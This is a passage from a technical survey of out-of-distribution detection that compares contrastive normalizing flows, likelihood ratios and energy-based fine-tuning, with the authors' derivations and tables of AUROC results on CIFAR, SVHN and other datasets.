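and rescaling removes the factor $\mu$. In the example, mixing half of $p$ into $q$ gives (0.3, 0.25, 0.25, 0.2). The differences shrink to (0.2, 0.05, −0.05, −0.2), and the positive difference is still (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0). This matters in practice, since nobody can remove every horse from a large web collection, and Schmier and colleagues found stable detection even when normal images made up ninety per cent of the second dataset. The training signal does become weaker, because every difference shrinks by the same factor while the noise from random batches does not. If the two datasets have the same distribution, the loss is zero for every model and there is nothing to learn.

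Input C makes up a fifth of the normal data, but the positive difference gives it no density because it is even more common among the outliers. A detector using this density would reject one normal example in five. Schmier and colleagues therefore recommend a broad second dataset. If $q$ is spread over a huge variety of images, it will be low at any one point, and $p$ should exceed it nearly everywhere that normal data occur.

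They also argue that requiring the density to integrate to one protects against inputs far from both datasets, since the optimal density is zero there. This holds only at the optimum. In a trained flow, the density in regions without examples depends on the architecture, as it does with maximum likelihood.

### What the clamp does to the theorem

To keep the loss finite, Schmier and colleagues stop rewarding the model once an outlier's log density has fallen to a threshold $\epsilon$:

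$$L_\epsilon(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log r(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\max(\log r(x),\,\epsilon)\bigr]$$

Below the threshold the outlier term is constant, so only the ordinary likelihood term affects the model. For an input such as C, which occurs in both datasets, the likelihood term therefore raises the density until it reaches the threshold. Above the threshold the outlier term is stronger and lowers the density again, so the density settles exactly at the threshold.

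With $\tau = e^\epsilon$ as the threshold on the probability scale, the optimum for each input is the value closest to $\tau$ in the range from $\max(p-q,0)/k$ to $p/k$, where $k$ again makes the total one. For the four inputs this gives:

| Threshold $\tau$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
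| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

The theorem thus holds approximately for a low threshold and fails gradually as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.2, the model no longer distinguishes B from C, although B is more common in the normal data and C is more common among the outliers. At 0.5, the outlier term is never active, so the model learns $p$ as it would without the second dataset.

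Schmier and colleagues tested both ends of this range by training a flow on one-dimensional data, with a standard Gaussian as the normal data and a broader Gaussian, centred at one, as the outliers. With a suitable threshold, the learned density closely matched the formula. With a threshold of $\epsilon = 0$, which is above the log density of the normal data everywhere, the outliers had no effect and the flow learned the standard Gaussian. With a very low threshold, the fit was worse where the density is high, which they attribute to the flow also having to model the tails.

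The same $\epsilon = 0$ worked well in their image experiments. This is possible because a density can exceed one, and presumably far exceeds one for the 128-dimensional, tightly clustered feature vectors that these flows model. For new data, they suggest first training an ordinary flow, then setting the threshold near the tenth percentile of the normal data's log density, shifted by a constant. The exact value seems to matter little for detection. With cats as the normal class, four thresholds all gave an AUROC of about 92.8%, because in each case the easy outliers ended up beyond the threshold and the hard ones overlapped with the cats.

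Elsharkawy and Kahn instead clamp the whole loss at −50 to prevent a collapse in which the flow rejects everything, with the log density of outliers falling faster than that of the normal data. But the positive difference is not the only solution that minimizes this clamped loss. In the example, an even split between A and B and the correct split both reach −50, where the loss is constant and there is no gradient to change the flow further. If their flows still come close to the formula, as one did in a test with two-dimensional Gaussians, it is because of the path that training takes before the loss reaches the floor.

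### Dividing by a second model

An older way of using a second dataset leaves the loss alone and changes the score. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained one autoregressive model on normal data and another on randomly perturbed copies of it, and ranked inputs by the log of the likelihood ratio:

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{g}}(x)} = \log p_{\text{in}}(x) - \log p_{\text{g}}(x)$$

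Low values of the ratio indicate outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the method as splitting an image into background and foreground. Perturbation destroys the foreground but leaves the background statistics largely intact, so both models learn the background and its contribution cancels in the ratio. Ren and colleagues reported large improvements on images and genomic sequences.

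The method depends on choosing the right perturbation. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) point out in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* that it has two settings to tune and that both models must capture the background equally well. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods that use perturbed inputs as auxiliary outliers fail on some test sets.

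Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the perturbed copies with real variety. Their second model is a Glow trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that Hendrycks and colleagues had used for outlier exposure. As the likelihoods of different Glow models are almost perfectly correlated, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, namely the preference for smooth images. One general model can also serve any number of narrower ones. They compared this with a ratio to the PNG file format, following a proposal by Serrà and colleagues to use an ordinary compressor as the general model. The table gives AUROC values, in per cent, for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10:

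| Divide the likelihood by | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8.8 | 51.7 | 69.3 |
| PNG | 75.4 | 57.3 | 83.6 |
| Glow on Tiny Images | 93.9 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| PixelCNN++ on Tiny Images | 16.6 | 53.4 | 16.8 |

The ratio to a matching Glow reverses the failure on SVHN without any penalty in training, and slightly exceeds the 93.1% that Ren and colleagues reported for the same pair of datasets. The cancellation is fragile, however, and fails in the last row, where the ratio is to PixelCNN++. PixelCNN++ fits natural photographs much better than Glow, and its advantage is larger on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN. Dividing by the PixelCNN++ likelihood therefore makes the normal photographs look like outliers.

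Taking a ratio can also worsen a score that already works. For a Glow trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, dividing by PNG lowers the AUROC from 98.3% to 74.4%. The result also depends on the choice of general data. In a test on brain scans, with one type of magnetic resonance image as normal and three others as outliers, the likelihood alone scored 53.3%. Dividing by the Tiny Images model raised this to 68.3%, and dividing by a model of all four scan types raised it to 78.3%.

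### Where the ratio breaks down

The ratio does not have to integrate to one, and it can be large far from both datasets, where both densities are close to zero. Suppose the normal data follow a Gaussian centred at one and the general data a Gaussian centred at zero, both with a standard deviation of one. The log ratio is then $x - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is 0.5 at $x = 1$, the centre of the normal data, and 9.5 at $x = 10$. By this measure, $x = 10$ is far more normal than $x = 1$, although the in-distribution density $p$ there is about $10^{-18}$. The positive difference is almost zero at $x = 10$ because it can never exceed $p/k$.

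Schmier and colleagues trained flows on a two-dimensional example with one Gaussian for each dataset. The ratio of two flows gave its most normal scores far from both Gaussians, whereas a single flow trained on the difference stayed high only around the normal data. In theory, a broader general distribution helps because its density falls more slowly, so the ratio drops towards zero in the tails. This is not guaranteed for trained models, because they have no training data in the tails and their errors there can be of any size.

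Schmier and colleagues tested fraud detection on credit card transactions. No broad collection of general transactions exists, so they made a substitute by shuffling each column of the table separately, which keeps each column's distribution but destroys the relations between columns. The ratio detected fraud with an AUROC of 41%, worse than chance. The flow trained on the difference reached 97.5%, but so did an ordinary flow that had never seen the shuffled data. This is consistent with what Kim and colleagues found: plain likelihood usually works well on tables, so auxiliary outliers have little to improve.

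### A classifier made of two densities

Schirrmeister and colleagues also put the ratio into the training loss. For an image $x'$ from the general dataset, their outlier loss is

$$L_{\text{o}} = -\lambda \,\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{g}}(x') - \log p_{\text{in}}(x')}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

This is the usual loss for a two-class classifier. The scaled log ratio is the logit, which $\sigma$ converts into the probability that the image belongs to the general dataset. The temperature $T$ is needed because log-likelihoods of whole images differ by hundreds or thousands. Without it, a gap of 20 would already give a probability near 1, and training would stop there. They set $T = 1000$, so a gap of 1,000 (about a third of a unit per dimension) gives a probability of 73%. They set the weight $\lambda$ to 6,000.

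The loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the gap grows. At a gap of 5,000, the gradient is less than 1% of its maximum, so the sigmoid acts as a soft clamp. Even so, some outliers numerically reached a log-likelihood of minus infinity. During training, Schirrmeister and colleagues dropped such images from the batch, or skipped the whole batch if this would have removed more than three quarters of it. During evaluation, they assigned them a log-likelihood of −3,000,000.

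The bigger difference from the margin loss is what the new loss compares. The margin loss compares two images under one model, so training has to make a smooth outlier less likely than a detailed photograph, even though smooth images naturally have a likelihood advantage of thousands of bits. The new loss compares the likelihoods that the in-distribution model and the general model assign to the same image. A smooth outlier is likely under the general model too, so the in-distribution model only has to assign it a lower likelihood than the general model does.

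They tested both losses with three scores. One is the raw likelihood and another is the ratio to the Tiny Images model. The third uses only the last of Glow's three scales. Glow sets aside half of its values after the first scale and half of the remainder after the second, so the last scale processes a quarter of them, on a coarse grid of 4 by 4 positions. Its share of the log-likelihood depends more on overall shapes. Between models trained on different datasets, this share has a mean correlation of 0.26, against 0.99 for the full likelihood. The results for CIFAR-10, as AUROC in per cent, are:

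| Test outliers | Outlier loss | Raw likelihood | Last scale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | none | 8.8 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| SVHN | margin | 84.2 | 84.2 | 96.5 |
| SVHN | two-model | 95.5 | 96.4 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 51.7 | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | margin | 72.3 | 71.7 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | two-model | 84.9 | 85.4 | 84.5 |
| LSUN | none | 69.3 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| LSUN | margin | 82.0 | 82.0 | 75.7 |
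| LSUN | two-model | 94.9 | 95.1 | 94.1 |

The loss based on two models scores best in every column. The margin loss greatly improves the raw-likelihood score, but it lowers the last-scale score on SVHN from 92.9% to 84.2% and the ratio score on LSUN from 89.2% to 75.7%. After training with either penalty, the raw likelihood and the last scale perform almost identically. This suggests that the penalty changes the last scale so that it outweighs the rest of the likelihood. If so, a crude penalty can erase useful information that the last scale had before.

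The largest gain on SVHN comes from ignoring the first two scales, which raises the AUROC from 8.8% to 92.9% without any penalty. However, the models had already seen some other images, because Schirrmeister and colleagues started them from the Glow trained on Tiny Images. The new loss helps most on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC does not exceed 72.3% without it. But CIFAR-100 comes from the same web collection as the auxiliary outliers, so it is also the test that most resembles training.

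The comparison is somewhat unfair to the margin loss. Schirrmeister and colleagues chose $T$ and $\lambda$ for their own loss by a short search on CIFAR-10. They also trained their models for 250 epochs, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had used the margin loss for two epochs of fine-tuning. Schirrmeister and colleagues report that detection with the margin loss dropped substantially late in training, so it might have done better with early stopping. But a loss that works only if training stops at the right time is hard to use when the test outliers are unknown.

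With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the gains were smaller. Against SVHN, the ratio score fell from 87.4% without an outlier loss to 82.2% with the new one. Applying the loss in both directions, so that the general model also learns to assign low likelihood to normal images, raised it to 85.4%. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, this two-way training gave the best ratio scores: 99.0% on SVHN, 86.8% on CIFAR-100 and 95.8% on LSUN.

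A plain classifier is a demanding rival for all this. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained one to separate the normal images from Tiny Images, with no density model involved, and used its output as the score. The next table sets it beside the ratio score after two-way training:

| Normal data | Test outliers | Two flows | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.0 | 93 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.8 | 89 |
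| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 95.8 | 93 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 85.4 | 73 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.4 | 89 |

The flows and the classifier each do better in three of the six comparisons. The flows' advantage is clearest on house numbers, while the classifier is better at telling the two CIFAR datasets apart.

Training with the outlier loss also changed which images scored highest. Among 120,000 images from Tiny Images, those of one constant colour again scored highest under an ordinary CIFAR-10 Glow. The ratio was highest for bluish images, some of them showing birds and planes. After training with the outlier loss, the highest-scoring images under all three scores were mostly ones that would fit into CIFAR-10.

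### Contrastive flows on pretrained features

Schmier and colleagues call a flow trained on the difference objective a contrastive normalizing flow. In their main experiments, they convert each image into 128 numbers with MoCo, a network trained on ImageNet without labels to give altered copies of the same image similar feature vectors. They rescale every vector to length one, add a little noise so that a density exists, and train the flow on these vectors, with ImageNet as the auxiliary outliers. One training run took about 30 minutes, compared with two to eight days for the pixel models of Schirrmeister and colleagues.

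With all of CIFAR-10 as normal data, the AUROC values, in per cent, were:

| Method on MoCo features | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow | 65.4 | 82.9 | 100 |
| Ratio of two flows | 68.3 | 84.7 | 100 |
| Flow with margin loss | 65.0 | 81.3 | 99.9 |
| Contrastive flow | 90.3 | 84.4 | 99.8 |
| Plain flow, fine-tuned on the difference | 84.7 | 84.7 | 99.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.6 | 83.8 | 99.9 |

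The flows differ clearly only on SVHN. The margin loss brings no improvement there, although it raised the AUROC of Glow on pixels from 8.8% to 84.2%. Fine-tuning can't be the reason, since a plain flow fine-tuned on the difference for just two epochs reached 84.7%. One possible explanation, which Schmier and colleagues did not test, is that the margin loss stops acting once ImageNet pictures score worse than normal ones by the required amount, and that this happens early on these features.

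The nearest-neighbour method in the last row of the table scores an input by its distance to the closest normal examples, with no density model and no outlier loss. On SVHN it comes within one point of the contrastive flow, whose results varied by 1.5 points between runs. The same method scored 29.5% when the feature vectors were not rescaled to length one. Rescaling therefore made a much larger difference than the choice between a trained flow and a simple distance. All of these methods, even the plain flow and nearest neighbours, use the auxiliary data indirectly, because MoCo learned its features from ImageNet.

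Experiments with one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as test outliers gave similar results. Averaged over the ten classes, the contrastive flow reached 96.5%, nearest neighbours 95.6%, the ratio of two flows 95.4% and the plain flow 95.2%. On planes, cars, birds, cats and deer, the margin loss averaged 95.0% and the contrastive flow 95.4%. For the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, a contrastive flow fine-tuned from an ordinary one averaged 95.7%, against 94.8% for nearest neighbours. Schmier and colleagues found the fine-tuned flow's advantage statistically significant, but it is small. ImageNet also contains all the CIFAR classes, so the flow had been trained on outliers of the kinds it was tested on.

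The contrastive flow's errors are sensible, since it did worst on pairs of similar animals. It scored 70.5% when deer were normal and horses were the outliers, and 72.3% when cats were normal and dogs were the outliers. These pairs would not be especially hard for a model that ranked images by smoothness.

Faces were harder, since ImageNet has no close-up portraits. Schmier and colleagues split the CelebA photographs by the gender label and treated one group as normal and the other as outliers. The contrastive flow averaged 85.3%, the margin loss 84.3%, the plain flow 81.3% and nearest neighbours 78.2%. The contrastive flow's average varied by 2.1 points between runs, so its result is indistinguishable from the margin loss's.

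Contrastive Glow models trained directly on pixels still beat ordinary Glow models and the ratio, but they detected unfamiliar outliers less well than the flows trained on MoCo features. Training on pixels was also less stable than training on features, and attempts to sample from the learned density produced invalid numbers. The cause is still unclear, but it may be that flows are built from smooth functions, while the positive difference drops to exactly zero along the boundary where $p$ and $q$ are equal.

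### Contrastive flows in 2025 and 2026

The most developed application so far is in particle physics, where Elsharkawy and Kahn used contrastive flows to estimate how many Higgs boson events a simulated dataset contains. At most a few events in a thousand are signal, and the detector may be miscalibrated in six ways. Simulations can supply as many examples of signal and background as needed, so this isn't outlier detection. The flows summarise how an event differs from the other class.

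The eight trained flows cover two categories of event, both directions (signal against background and background against signal) and two values of the weight $c$. A flow trained on signal against background keeps only signal-rich regions when $c = 2$, and keeps more of the signal overall when $c = 0.5$. A classifier then took the flows' densities and the 28 original measurements as input, and was trained on 1,000 simulated datasets with different miscalibrations.

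Ordinary coupling layers were unstable at the sharp edge of the positive difference. Elsharkawy and Kahn alternated them with quadratic layers and added gates that can switch a transformation off. This made training stable, but a quadratic function takes the same values on both sides of its turning point, so the flow is invertible and its density properly normalised only if the inputs stay on one side.

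In 1,000 simulated experiments, the method's confidence intervals had an average width of 0.438 and contained the true value 67.2% of the time, close to the target of 68.3%. A likelihood-based method without contrastive flows had intervals of width 0.998, which contained the true value 70.1% of the time, and took 41 minutes compared with five for the first method. Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues (2025) report in *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* that the contrastive-flow method tied for first place in an international competition with an entry that used a different approach.

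It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the contrastive flows, because the third method in the comparison, a classifier without flow densities, did much worse but also did not estimate the miscalibration. Experiments with ten-dimensional Gaussians isolate the effect better. In these, a classifier given the flow's density as an extra input was the most accurate under large distortions of the data, while a plain classifier was the most accurate under small ones.

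*Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) looks for anomalies in networks whose connections change over time. It avoids the unbounded loss by setting two fixed boundaries on log-likelihood, penalising normal examples below the upper boundary and known anomalies above the lower one. Each penalty grows with the size of the violation and is zero if there is none. Unlike the margin loss, this constrains the level of both scores as well as the gap between them. However, many different densities satisfy both conditions, so no formula describes what the flow learns.

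*ResAD++* (2025) detects anomalies in images of classes it has not trained on. Its flow maps normal features to one simple distribution and anomalous features to another. Training maximises the likelihood of each feature under its own distribution and never lowers a likelihood. A further loss term directly trains a classification score, which compares a feature's likelihoods under the two distributions. *Contrastive Flow Matching* (2025) instead modifies the training of image generators so that different conditions produce more distinct images, and reports better images with fewer steps.

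Many flows are still trained without auxiliary outliers. *Distillation of a Normalising Flow into a Compact Symbolic Expression* (2026) describes a detector for unexpected particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The underlying RealNVP was trained on 2.8 million simulated events of known physics, each described by 57 numbers, and its outlier score is the plain negative log-likelihood.

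## How do energy-based models use outlier data?

Maximum likelihood already trains an energy-based model on negative examples, which are samples from the model. Auxiliary outliers can replace these samples or be added to them. Replacing them greatly reduces the computation needed for training, but it removes the part of training that corrects the energy far from both datasets. Papers on outlier detection also use "energy" for a number computed from an ordinary classifier, which is not trained to model a density over images.

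### Negatives from the model itself

The negative log-likelihood of an energy-based model is the average energy of the normal data plus the log of the normalising constant:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{p}[E(x)] + \log Z$$

The gradient of $\log Z$ is minus the average gradient of the energy over samples from the model. With $p_\theta$ for the model's distribution, this gives

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\nabla E(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[\nabla E(x)]$$

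Each training step lowers the energy of normal examples and raises the energy of the model's own samples. If the model gives low energy to a region without data, samples appear there and training raises the region's energy. *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation* (2016) describes this as training a classifier to separate data from samples, which should be difficult by the end of training. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows that other training methods use the same contrast between data and negatives, including noise-contrastive estimation, which takes its negatives from a known noise distribution.

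Producing the samples is the expensive part. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, used Langevin dynamics, which changes an image in small steps towards lower energy and adds random noise at each step:

$$x_{k} = x_{k-1} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\nabla_x E(x_{k-1}) + \omega_k, \qquad \omega_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda)$$

Long chains of small steps would give exact samples, but they take too much computation for training. Du and Mordatch therefore used short chains, starting 95% of them from a buffer of earlier samples and the rest from uniform noise. They also added a weak penalty on squared energies. Without it, the difference in energy between data and samples stayed stable, but the energies themselves drifted until they caused numerical errors.

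They trained such a model on CIFAR-10 without any outlier data and compared it with two density models. The AUROC values, in per cent, were:

| Test outliers | PixelCNN++ | Glow | Energy-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 32 | 24 | 63 |
| Textures | 33 | 27 | 48 |
| Images of one colour | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Uniform noise | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blends of two CIFAR-10 images | 71 | 59 | 70 |
| Average | 47 | 42 | 62 |

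Du and Mordatch attribute the improvement partly to the sampled negatives, which help remove low-energy regions that contain no data. However, all three models detect uniform noise perfectly, and without that test the energy-based model averages only 53%, close to chance. In most pairs, it still ranks a single-colour image as more normal than a CIFAR-10 photograph.

Sampling may miss such images because they are so few. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) point out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that an image can have a very high density and still almost never be sampled if the density around it is low. Training would then rarely raise the image's energy.

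### Negatives from a dataset

Suppose training also lowers the log-likelihood of auxiliary outliers, with distribution $q$ and a weight $c$ between zero and one. The loss becomes

$$-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p_\theta(x)] + c\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{p}[E(x)] - c\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[E(x)] + (1-c)\log Z$$

The gradient of $\log Z$ still requires samples from the model, but with weight $1-c$. In effect, a fraction $c$ of the negatives comes from the outlier dataset and the rest from the model. Training reaches equilibrium when this mixture matches the normal data, so that $p = cq + (1-c)p_\theta$. Solving for the model gives $p_\theta = (p - cq)/(1-c)$ wherever $p$ exceeds $cq$. This is the weighted positive difference that Elsharkawy and Kahn derived for flows.

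At $c = 1$ the $\log Z$ term disappears, so training needs no sampling. The loss is the average energy of normal data minus the average energy of auxiliary outliers. Any network with a single output can be trained on it with ordinary gradient descent. Like the corresponding loss for flows, the loss has no lower bound.

When the negatives come only from an outlier dataset, the loss ignores the energy of images in neither dataset. Suppose only three images are possible. The normal image has an energy of 0, the auxiliary outlier has an energy of 5, and a third image, which is in neither dataset, has an energy of −10. The loss is 0 − 5 = −5, whatever the energy of the third image, yet the model's density places more than 99.99% of the probability on that image. Under maximum likelihood, nearly every sample from the model would be the third image, and training would immediately raise its energy.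 With dataset negatives alone, its energy depends only on how the network generalises from the other two.

Negatives sampled from the model become more like normal data as training succeeds, so they continue to reveal where the model is wrong. A fixed outlier dataset doesn't change, so it contributes little more to training once the network can easily separate it from the normal data.

A third source of negatives is a generator, a separate network that learns to produce them. *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this approach is unstable. If $p_g$ is the distribution of the generated images, the usual training objective is a lower bound that falls short of the negative log-likelihood by exactly $D_{KL}(p_g \| p_\theta)$. The energy network can therefore lower its loss by widening this gap without fitting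 the data any better. In a test on toy data, the energy of the training examples drifted towards minus infinity. Geng, Wang and colleagues stabilised training by having the energy network minimise an upper bound instead, while the generator maximises the lower bound.

The same formula applies to a fixed outlier dataset, with $q$ in place of $p_g$. Training then fits the normal data and increases the divergence between the outliers and the model. This increase is the aim in outlier detection, although it is an error in density estimation, so the loss has to be limited in some other way.

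### A classifier read as an energy-based model

A classifier with $K$ classes computes one logit per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and turns these into class probabilities with the softmax function. Grathwohl and colleagues noticed that the same logits can define an energy for the input:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(f_k(x))$$

Adding the same amount to all the logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by that amount. For example, an image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has a top-class probability of 94% and an energy of about −4.1. Adding 3 to each logit keeps the probability at 94% but lowers the energy to about −7.1. Ordinary classifier training therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, and Grathwohl and colleagues used that level to represent a density.

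The joint energy-based model (JEM) is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss for the class probabilities and maximum likelihood with Langevin samples for the energy. It uses no auxiliary outliers. On CIFAR-10 it classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same family, and training took about 36 hours on one GPU.

JEM's energy detected outliers better than Glow's likelihood but worse than JEM's own class probabilities. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the outliers, the energy reached an AUROC of 67%, while the probability of the top class reached 89%. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the figures were 67% and 87%. Both scores come from the same network, but they differ because the class probabilities reflect features that distinguish animals from vehicles, whereas the density also has to account for smoothness and colour.

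### Fine-tuning for an energy gap

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, dropped the density training and kept the formula. They start from an ordinary classifier and compute

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(f_k(x)/T)$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the largest logit dominates. Higher temperatures made detection worse, so $T$ is set to 1, which gives the formula used in JEM.

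Energy can be more informative than the probability of the top class because it reflects the overall level of the logits. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image have top-class probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The energy score needs no further training or outlier data.

To widen the gap, they fine-tune the classifier on normal images and auxiliary outliers. The loss adds two squared hinge terms to the cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.1:

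$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\bigr]$$

The loss penalizes a normal image if its energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$ and an outlier if its energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. With the two energies given earlier, the penalty would be $11.81^2 \approx 139$ for the normal image and $2.11^2 \approx 4.5$ for the outlier. For this pair, the loss would mostly lower the energy of the normal image.

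The paper's main text swaps the candidate values for $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$, so anyone repeating the experiment should take them from the appendix. With −5 for normal images and −23 for outliers, any energy between the two values would satisfy both terms of the loss, so the loss would create no gap between normal images and outliers.

Liu and colleagues also tried a loss with a single margin, $\max(0, E(x_{\text{in}}) - E(x_{\text{out}}) + m)$, which has the same form as the loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used for PixelCNN++. The difference between the energies became stable, but their values did not. In PixelCNN++, the ordinary likelihood term keeps the values from drifting. Cross-entropy can't do this, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. Two fixed margins constrain the values directly, but both margins have to be chosen. Liu and colleagues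 chose them on validation data, following the procedure of Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Results on CIFAR

The auxiliary outliers again came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Fine-tuning lasted ten epochs and took about six minutes on one GPU. The next table gives averages over six sets of test outliers: SVHN, textures, the scene datasets Places365 and iSUN, and two versions of LSUN. FPR95 here is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images. All values are percentages.

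| Normal data | Method | Auxiliary outliers | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Top-class probability | no | 51.0 | 90.9 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | no | 33.0 | 91.9 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform predictions on outliers | yes | 8.5 | 98.3 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy fine-tuning | yes | 3.3 | 98.9 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Top-class probability | no | 80.4 | 75.5 | 24.0 |
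| CIFAR-100 | Energy | no | 73.6 | 79.6 | 24.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform predictions on outliers | yes | 58.1 | 85.2 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy fine-tuning | yes | 47.6 | 88.5 | 24.6 |

The rows with uniform predictions show the classifier version of outlier exposure from 2018, which trains the model to give every class the same probability on auxiliary outliers. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from the outlier data, which reduce FPR95 from 33.0% to 3.3% for the energy score, while the choice between the two outlier losses accounts for only about five points. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model once, with a fixed random seed, so the table does not show how much the results vary between runs.

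The CIFAR-100 averages hide large differences between test sets. Fine-tuning cut the share of accepted images from 85.8% to 29.0% on SVHN, but only from 79.5% to 64.8% on the resized LSUN scenes. A rival method, which measures an image's distance to the class averages in the network's feature space and uses no outlier loss, accepted only 21.2% of the LSUN scenes. On Places365 it did much worse, accepting 88.8% of images against 51.2% for energy fine-tuning.

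### Why this energy need not be a log-density

Liu and colleagues describe energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs. Any energy defines a density as long as $Z$ is finite, but cross-entropy does not determine whether that density resembles the distribution of the data. Adding any function of the input, $h(x)$, to every logit changes the energy to $E(x) - h(x)$ but leaves the class probabilities and the loss exactly the same. A perfect classifier could therefore have any energy function, depending on the choice of $h$.

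The argument for the alignment is that cross-entropy lowers the energy of the correct class, which dominates the sum over all classes. But the loss also raises the energies of the other classes by the same total amount, and shifting all logits by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. In practice, trained networks do tend to give larger logits to familiar images, but this useful regularity comes from how networks learn and doesn't follow from the loss.

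Fine-tuning sets the level of the energy but does not make it a measure of density. The hinge terms penalize normal images with energy above one threshold and auxiliary outliers with energy below another. They use no samples from the model and no estimate of $Z$, so they do not ensure that a common kind of normal image has lower energy than a rare kind.

The next table compares the different meanings of energy on three sets of test outliers, with CIFAR-10 as normal data and AUROC in per cent:

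| What the energy comes from | Negatives in training | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based model of images (2019) | its own samples | 63 | 50 | 70 |
| Classifier that also learns a density (JEM) | its own samples | 67 | 67 | 75 |
| Ordinary classifier | none | 91 | 87 | 78 |
| Classifier fine-tuned for an energy gap | auxiliary outliers | 99 | 94 | 100 |

The figures in the first row come from Grathwohl and colleagues. Liu and colleagues list different ones for that model, including 43% on SVHN, but these match the results for its class probabilities. With either set of figures, the two models that learned a density are the weakest detectors, and an ordinary classifier that didn't learn one does better on all three datasets. The success of energy fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that density estimation works for outlier detection. The class labels and the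 auxiliary outliers probably explain most of that success.

### Comparing energies instead of fixing them

Later work has questioned the fixed margins. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that $-\log p(x) = E(x) + \log Z$ and that $Z$ changes whenever the network changes. Ignoring $Z$ does not affect how a finished model ranks inputs. During fine-tuning, however, a normal image's energy can fall without the image becoming more probable, because $Z$ may grow at the same time. They tracked $Z$ while fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and found that it fluctuated widely, but they approximated it by a sum over the images in a benchmark, which gives little information about the rest of the input space.

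Their solution is to train on differences, in which $\log Z$ cancels. They also replace the auxiliary outliers with altered copies of normal images, which they rotate, blur, cut up and rearrange, partly cover, add noise to or reduce to outlines. For a normal image $x$ and an altered copy $x^+$ of another normal image, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{E(x^+) - E(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

with $\beta = 10$. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, which minimisation requires.) The loss shrinks smoothly as the gap grows, so it needs no margins.

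A theorem supports the use of altered copies. It assumes that an altered copy has sufficiently higher energy than the normal image, and that the outlier lies close to this copy in the network's feature space. The outlier must then also have higher energy than the normal image, because energy can only change at a limited rate across that space. The theorem does not cover outliers far from every altered copy, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network may not satisfy the assumption.

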